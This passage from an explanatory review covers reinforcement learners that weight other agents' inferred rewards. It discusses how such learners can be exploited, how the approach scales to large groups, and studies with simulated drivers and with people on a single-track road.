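A weight high enough for cooperation also makes a learner easy to exploit, as happened with the agents of Albarracin and colleagues. Over ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects scores 50 against a learner with a weight (w) of 0.5. Lowering the weight does not help, because the learner needs a higher weight to cooperate with cooperators than to cooperate with defectors. Any fixed weight that makes it cooperate with cooperators therefore makes it cooperate with defectors too.

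The weight can instead depend on what the partner did. Suppose the learner sets w to 0.5 in the first round and after each round in which the partner cooperated, and to 0 after each defection. It then follows the strategy *tit for tat*, in which a player copies its partner's previous move. A partner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, 14 in total, while one that always cooperates gets 30. Defecting no longer benefits the partner, except in the last round if the partner knows that it is the last.

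There is some evidence that such *conditional cooperation* works for reinforcement learners in larger games. Kong and colleagues put a LASE agent in Clean Up with three programmed partners, of which one always cleaned, one only took apples and one moved at random. The LASE agent gave the largest share of its reward to the cleaner and much less to the one that only took apples.

They then paired it with three selfish agents that were still learning. It got one of them to clean by rewarding helpful actions, so it could collect apples itself. For comparison, they replaced it with an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward. The group's total was about the same, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned nothing. One such agent among selfish ones is therefore enough to raise the total.

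Yang and colleagues designed agents that reward one another for particular actions, and proved that two of these agents learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The rewards are conditional by design, because an agent can reward cooperation and give nothing for defection. Each agent also counts the rewards it gives as a loss, in the same units as its own rewards.

Conditional cooperation has weaknesses of its own:

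- The learner has to recognise defection. Willis and colleagues note that this can be difficult, and that a partner has an incentive to cheat if it can avoid punishment. If two players of tit for tat mistake one cooperative move for a defection, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake happens to end the cycle.
- A weight that changes within an episode lets a learner collect reward from leftover shaping, as described earlier. Keeping each partner's weight constant until the episode ends avoids this.
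- Agents that cannot return a favour get nothing. The agent at the shut door can never do anything for the learner at the lever, so LASE would give it a weight of 0. A designer could set a minimum weight for everyone and add more for partners that cooperate.

An observed agent can also exploit the learner by exaggerating its preferences. Suppose an agent values going through a door at 0.5 more than eating an apple. If it chooses noisily with a rationality parameter of 1, it picks the door 62% of the time. A learner with a w of 1/2 that loses 1 reward by opening the door will open it only if it infers that the agent benefits by more than 1. If the agent instead chooses the door 88% of the time whenever it is open, the learner infers a difference of 2 and opens the door. The agent loses almost nothing by exaggerating, since it only has to choose what it already prefers more consistently.

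This trick doesn't work on self-referenced learners, because they ignore what others choose. But an agent could still make them underestimate its reward by eating apples out of their sight. And if LASE predicts its partners accurately, a partner can increase its share by helping only half the time.

Limiting how much weight any agent can receive reduces what that agent can gain by deception. A learner can also look for choices that are hard to fake, such as an agent repeatedly giving up something it clearly values. This evidence takes longer to collect, and it favours agents that have more to spare.

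### When another agent wants something harmful

Acting on an inferred reward can do harm even when the inference is perfectly accurate. Suppose an observed agent earns 5 each time it knocks another agent down, and the victim loses 20. A learner that gives weight to the attacker's reward but not the victim's will help the attacker, and a higher weight will make it help more.

If the agent attacks out of spite, the method of Villin and Dimitrakakis can keep that spite out of the inferred reward. It does not help if the agent enjoys knocking others down regardless of what the victim feels.

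The learner can also count everyone affected. If it gives both agents the same weight, each attack counts as 5 − 20 = −15, so it has a reason to prevent attacks. But this depends on the scale of the estimates, and enough agents who mildly enjoy the attack could outweigh the victim. The weights on different agents matter too. In an illustration by Alamdari and colleagues, one agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through its garden. A learner that gives this agent a weight of 1 walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route as well. A large weight on even a harmless wish, like protecting a garden, can therefore burden someone who has little to do with the learner's task.

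A limit on harm protects a victim more reliably than a sum of rewards does, because no amount of enjoyment by others can justify exceeding the limit. The learner could refuse to take part in anything that leaves someone worse off than if the learner had done nothing. Somebody still has to decide which losses count, since stopping an agent that is used to taking others' apples makes that agent worse off too.

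Designers can also remove particular events from the inferred reward, for example by giving no weight to an agent's enjoyment of attacks. This is only possible if the reward consists of events that people can recognise. When designers do this, the learner no longer simply adopts the preferences it infers, because the designer has decided which ones deserve weight. Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set the caring coefficients to harm others on purpose, or to favour some agents unfairly. If a coefficient is negative, the learner can use an accurate estimate of another agent's reward to hurt that agent.

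## Does the approach work with many agents, large environments and people?

A learner that gives weight to the agents around it needs to estimate each one's reward. It needs only one estimate in the room with the door, but on a busy street it would need dozens. It would have to infer them from people's behaviour, and the street would have too many possible states to list.

### What each extra agent costs

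If one learner infers a separate reward for each agent it observes, its work grows in proportion to the number of agents. If all N agents in a group do this for each other, the group needs N(N − 1) reward models, which is 20 for five agents and 9,900 for a hundred.

Self-reference needs only one model per agent, but every agent still has to assess every other agent at every step. Mohamed and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of N² network evaluations per step for N agents, and call it their method's main computational overhead compared with selfish learning. Twelve agents need about 144 evaluations per step, and a hundred would need 10,000. Evaluating a network takes much less computation than training one, so self-reference should still cope with larger groups than a method that trains a model for every pair.

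The largest group they tried had twelve agents, in Escape Room. They compared 16 variants of self-reference and chose the settings separately for each group size. The table gives totals as a share of the best possible total. Selfish learners scored about 0 at every size.

| Agents | Best self-referenced variant | Benevolent agents, estimates in the update | Variants that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
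| 2 | 100% | 100% | 7 of 16 |
| 3 | 100% | 69% | 3 of 16 |
| 5 | 100% | 93% | 3 of 16 |
| 7 | 100% | 82% | 2 of 16 |
| 10 | 100% | 69% | 2 of 16 |
| 12 | 100% | 0% | 2 of 16 |

At least one variant always worked, but a designer would have had to try many to find it. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the decline in the third column to dilution. The policy update averages the other agents' scores, so each score has a weight of only 1/(N − 1).

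Agents that knew the true rewards also did worse in larger groups, so errors in the estimates can't fully explain the decline. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with true rewards ate 820 apples in groups of three but only 345 in groups of seven. In Commons Harvest with nine agents, nearly every kind of learner with a social preference collapsed, whether it used true rewards or estimates, and several ended with totals below −1,700. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an inequity-averse agent has more agents to fall behind in a larger group, but they have not tested this separately.

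### A benefit that shrinks in the average

Dilution also affects the combined reward. Suppose the room with the door holds N agents, and only one of them wants to go through. Opening the door still costs the learner 1 and brings that agent 10. If the learner averages the inferred rewards of the N − 1 others, the benefit counts as 10/(N − 1), and the learner opens the door only when

w / (1 − w) > (N − 1) / 10

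| Agents in the room | Benefit in the average | Social weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 21 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 10/11 |

With 21 agents, a learner that puts a weight of 2/3 on the average reward of the others counts each of them only a tenth as much as itself. The advice not to go above 1/2 was meant for two agents and does not carry over to an average. If a designer sets the weight in a small test and then uses the learner among many agents, it will stop opening doors for them.

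If the learner adds the inferred rewards instead of averaging them, the threshold for w / (1 − w) stays at 1/10 however many bystanders there are. But actions that affect everybody can then outweigh the learner's own task. If it counts each of 20 others half as much as itself, it will give up almost 10 of its own reward to bring each of them 1. The designer may want that, but errors add up in the same way. If the learner wrongly infers that each of 20 bystanders gains 0.2 from an open door, the sum is too high by 4. Averaging reduces this error to 0.2, but it also reduces a true total benefit of 10 to 0.5, so the error matters just as much.

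### When the others want different things

For a fixed group, sums and averages rank the options in the same order, but other rules can reverse that order. Suppose the learner shares the room with a walker, who gains 10 if the door opens, and two readers, who each lose 3 because of the draught. The table shows how well off each of them would be overall.

| Door | Walker | Each reader | Sum | Average | Worst-off | Product |
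|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 4 | 6 | 16 | 5.3 | 4 | 144 |
| Open | 14 | 3 | 20 | 6.7 | 3 | 126 |

A learner that goes by the sum or the average has a reason to open the door. It loses 1 by doing so, so it opens the door only if its social weight is above 1/5 with the sum or above 3/7 with the average. A learner that considers only the worst-off agent keeps the door shut, because opening it would leave the readers with less than the walker has now. The product, which favours equal outcomes but still depends on every agent's outcome, is also slightly higher with the door shut.

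To use the sum, the learner has to know what each agent gains or loses, on a common scale. For the worst-off rule and the product, it also has to know how well off each agent is to begin with. Suppose the walker's reward is 2 lower than assumed, whether the door is open or shut. The sum still favours opening the door by 4, but now the other two rules favour it as well. The learner cannot infer these starting levels from behaviour, because even the method of Villin and Dimitrakakis, with ideal recordings of several groups, determines each agent's rewards only up to an additive constant.

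The rules also differ in how easily an agent can manipulate them. An agent can dominate a sum of rewards by exaggerating how much it enjoys something. Exaggerating enjoyment doesn't help under the worst-off rule, but an agent can get the learner's full attention by seeming miserable.

The choice of rule also affects which learners look successful. Mohamed and colleagues evaluated groups by their total return and by their *Nash welfare*, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns and so behaves like the product in the table. They tried many settings in Clean Up with three, five and seven agents. At each size, the highest total return came from a setting where learners had true rewards, and the highest Nash welfare came from one with self-referenced learners. With five agents, the benevolent learners with true rewards averaged about 306 apples each but had a Nash welfare of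 only 70, because some ate almost nothing.

However, agents can achieve high Nash welfare without concern for others. In Commons Harvest, the control agents that only rescaled their own reward had the highest Nash welfare.

### Why large environments are hard

Methods that compute a new equilibrium for every candidate reward are slow even in small games and quickly become impractical in larger ones.

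Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their helpful partner in a kitchen with 3,420 states. Two chefs with five actions each have 25 joint actions, so there are 85,500 combinations of state and joint action. A program can work out how good a pair of policies is for one chef by making repeated passes through all the combinations, updating each value from the values of the states that follow. If γ is 0.9, it takes about 66 passes, or 5.6 million updates, to make the initial error a thousand times smaller. If finding an equilibrium takes 100 rounds of adjusting the policies, and the observer tries 10,000 candidate rewards, the total is 5.6 trillion updates.

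The last two figures are only for illustration, but Villin and Dimitrakakis did leave their direct method out of the kitchen experiment because it took too much computation. They also left out the version of their policy-oriented method that has to find each agent's best response. The version they kept doesn't have to do this, so it would avoid the factor of 100 in this example.

Even this saving does not help if there are too many states to list. The Clean Up map of Mohamed and colleagues has 25 × 18 cells, so five agents could be arranged in up to 450⁵ ways, or about 18 trillion, before counting the apples and the waste. Villin and Dimitrakakis chose the largest environments they could handle without neural networks. They leave larger environments, and those whose rules the observer does not know, to future work.

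Neural networks don't need a list of every state because they apply what they learn in one state to similar states. The adversarial method of Yu and colleagues and the Q-learning method of Haynam and colleagues can therefore work in larger environments, and neither solves for a new equilibrium each time the reward changes. But both return a single reward function instead of a range of plausible ones, so the learner cannot tell which of its estimates are unreliable. A network can also be badly wrong about situations unlike those in the recordings, and a learner that starts helping will create such situations.

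In the random games of Villin and Dimitrakakis, both of these methods had errors in the intrinsic rewards about three times as large as the policy-oriented method's when given recordings of the same single group. Those games were small enough to solve without neural networks, so the comparison does not show how much using neural networks reduces accuracy.

### Rotated and mirrored recordings

Learning a reward function for many agents in a large environment takes many recordings, and recording several robots at once is expensive. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) use symmetry to get extra examples from each recording. If a group of robots chases a target north, the same chase rotated by 90 degrees is an equally good example of a chase east.

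Their method turns each recording into eight by applying four rotations, including the original at 0 degrees, and four reflections. It transforms positions and directions of movement but leaves quantities such as distances unchanged. The method otherwise follows adversarial IRL, but the network that distinguishes the experts' behaviour from the learners' also trains on transformed versions of both. Tian and colleagues prove that, if the symmetry holds, the extra copies never increase the worst-case error in the inferred reward.

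Tian and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks: gathering in one place, chasing a faster target, and moving in the same direction. With ten agents and between 100 and 2,000 recordings, depending on the task, policies trained with symmetry earned more of the true reward than those trained without it, and often matched policies trained on more recordings. In the gathering task, groups of 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents scored −28, −23, −30 and −26, so scores did not fall steadily as the groups grew. They report that the versions without symmetry got worse with more agents.

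They also ran the policies on small wheeled robots. In one test five robots had to gather, and in another four robots chased a fifth. The total distance (less is better) was 13% lower with symmetry in the first test and 17% lower in the second. They report one figure per method and no margins of error.

These tasks are cooperative, and the results mostly measure how well the policies perform, not how accurate the inferred rewards are. Symmetry can't show how much one agent values something compared with another, because a rotated recording contains the same choices as the original. It also can't separate altruism from self-interest, and it can introduce errors where the symmetry doesn't hold. For example, everyone drives on the right in a mirror image of British traffic, so a learner trained on both versions would infer that drivers don't care which side they use.

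### Telling agents from everything else

All the methods described so far need a list of agents, and most also need a record of what each agent did at each step. A robot in a kitchen gets only a stream of images, in which people, pets, curtains and a dripping tap all move.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to find an agent and reconstruct its policy from such a stream, without labels. Their starting point is an agent that has already learned a different task. It has a network that summarises what it sees, a model that predicts the effects of actions, and a Q-function. The system copies all three and uses them as a first guess about how any agent works:

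1. It summarises the current scene and predicts what would happen after each possible action.
2. It scores the actions with the Q-function and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule.
3. It combines the predictions according to these probabilities and compares the result with what actually happened next.
4. It adjusts the networks to predict better. One penalty keeps them close to the original agent's, and another discourages them from spreading the probability over many actions.

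If something in the scene behaves like an agent, the system can improve its predictions by adjusting its estimate of what that agent values. It can't improve its predictions of random movement this way.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this on a 15 × 15 grid. The original agent had learned to collect food. The system then watched another agent that earned its reward by reaching the lower-left edge, while a decoy moved at random. Next, the system played the other agent's game using the Q-function it had reconstructed. Averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched, so it must have learned that agent's goal despite the decoy.

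A decoy that moves at random is easy to tell from an agent, though. A self-closing door returns to the same position every time, much as an agent with a goal would, so a learner might mistake it for an agent and try to help it close. The test also had only one real agent, a full view of the grid and an original agent with the same structure as the observed one. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility.

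A learner would also need a reward to add to its own. It could calculate one from the reconstructed Q-function, as Klein and colleagues do, but that reward might not reflect how strong the observed agent's preferences are, because the penalty on spread-out probabilities pushes the system towards treating every choice as firm. Kuhn and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system makes a learner less selfish, but they plan to combine the learner's policy with the observed agent's in later work.

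### Simulated drivers

Road traffic is an obvious application, since it involves many agents, a large environment and people. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente et al., 2021) tests an early attempt, SymCoDrive, in a simulation where a car tries to join a busy motorway. No single car can make enough room for the merging car, so several autonomous cars have to act together.

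Each autonomous car trains on a weighted sum of its own driving performance, the performance of the other autonomous cars, and the utility of the human-driven cars. The last term includes a bonus when a human driver merges. It divides each human driver's utility by a power of the distance, so nearby drivers count most, and a hundred cars far down the road do not reduce the weight of the one trying to merge. All autonomous cars use copies of the same network, so the number of networks does not grow with the number of cars.

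When the other autonomous cars were selfish, both human-driven and autonomous cars failed most attempts to merge. Most attempts succeeded when the other autonomous cars gave weight to both human and autonomous drivers. In the most varied test episodes, 4.8% ended in a crash and 1.0% in a failed merge. With three older network designs, 13% to 79% of such episodes ended in a crash, so the result depended on the network as well as the reward.

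A medium level of altruism worked best. Strongly altruistic cars made traffic less efficient by slowing down and holding back the cars behind them to protect the merging car. Toghi and colleagues used about 4,650 GPU-hours to tune the networks and the weights, equivalent to more than six months on a single GPU.

The "human drivers" were standard mathematical models of driving. Toghi and colleagues set the drivers' utility by hand, for example as their speed, rather than inferring it from behaviour. If a real driver preferred to go slowly, a car trained this way would still try to make them go faster. The car could instead estimate each driver's reward, but it would have to do so within seconds of meeting a stranger.

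### People on a single-track road

Oliveira and colleagues inferred rewards from recordings of people but tested them on simulated agents. In *A Socially Aware Reinforcement Learning Agent for The Single Track Road Problem*, Shapira and Azaria (2021) had people play against the learner itself. They used a simple grid game that represents a road too narrow for two cars to pass. The learner trained on a weighted sum of its own utility and the human's. In games with people, its own score was significantly higher than those of the other agents they tried, including one that maximised only its own utility.

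Their explanation is that people are hard to predict. A learner trained against a model of human behaviour relies on the model's mistakes, and people are likely to depart from the model in ways that benefit them. An example with invented rewards shows how concern for the human can then pay off:

| What happens | Learner's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learner gives way | 6 | 8 |
| Learner drives on, human backs up | 10 | −5 |
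| Learner drives on, human stands firm | −5 | 0 |

Suppose the model predicts that people back up 80% of the time. Driving on then seems to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 to the learner, while giving way is worth 6, so a selfish learner drives on. But people do better by standing firm, and if they actually back up only half the time, the learner gets 2.5 on average. The same model predicts that driving on gives the human −4, so a learner with a social weight above 1/13 gives way. Its model is just as faulty, but it avoids a plan that works only if people act against their own interests.

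A later study, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans* (Shapira and Azaria, 2022), reports that this approach worked in two games. When the researchers had little data about people, they could not build an accurate model, and the learner that relied on it did badly. The learner that also gave weight to the human's utility earned significantly more, and its combined result with the human was better too.

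In both studies, the formula for the weight is meant to raise the learner's own score, which limits what they can show about making learners less selfish. If the learner could predict people perfectly, by definition no other policy would earn it more than the selfish one, and this reason for considering people would disappear. A designer who wants the learner to help people for their own sake has to choose the weight on other grounds. The formula in the first study also depends on how similar the two utility functions are, so somebody has to know or estimate the human's. A game's rules can specify it, but on a real road the learner would have to infer it.

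Games with people could also test that inference. Researchers could pay participants according to a rule hidden from the learner, such as a bonus for arriving early or for avoiding a particular route. They would then know the participants' main incentive and could compare a selfish learner with one that knows the payment rule and one that has to infer it from how people play. Simulated people could make such tests cheaper, and Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest using large language models as stand-ins for human decision-making. But a learner that does well with simulated people may still misread real people if their mistakes differ from the simulated ones.
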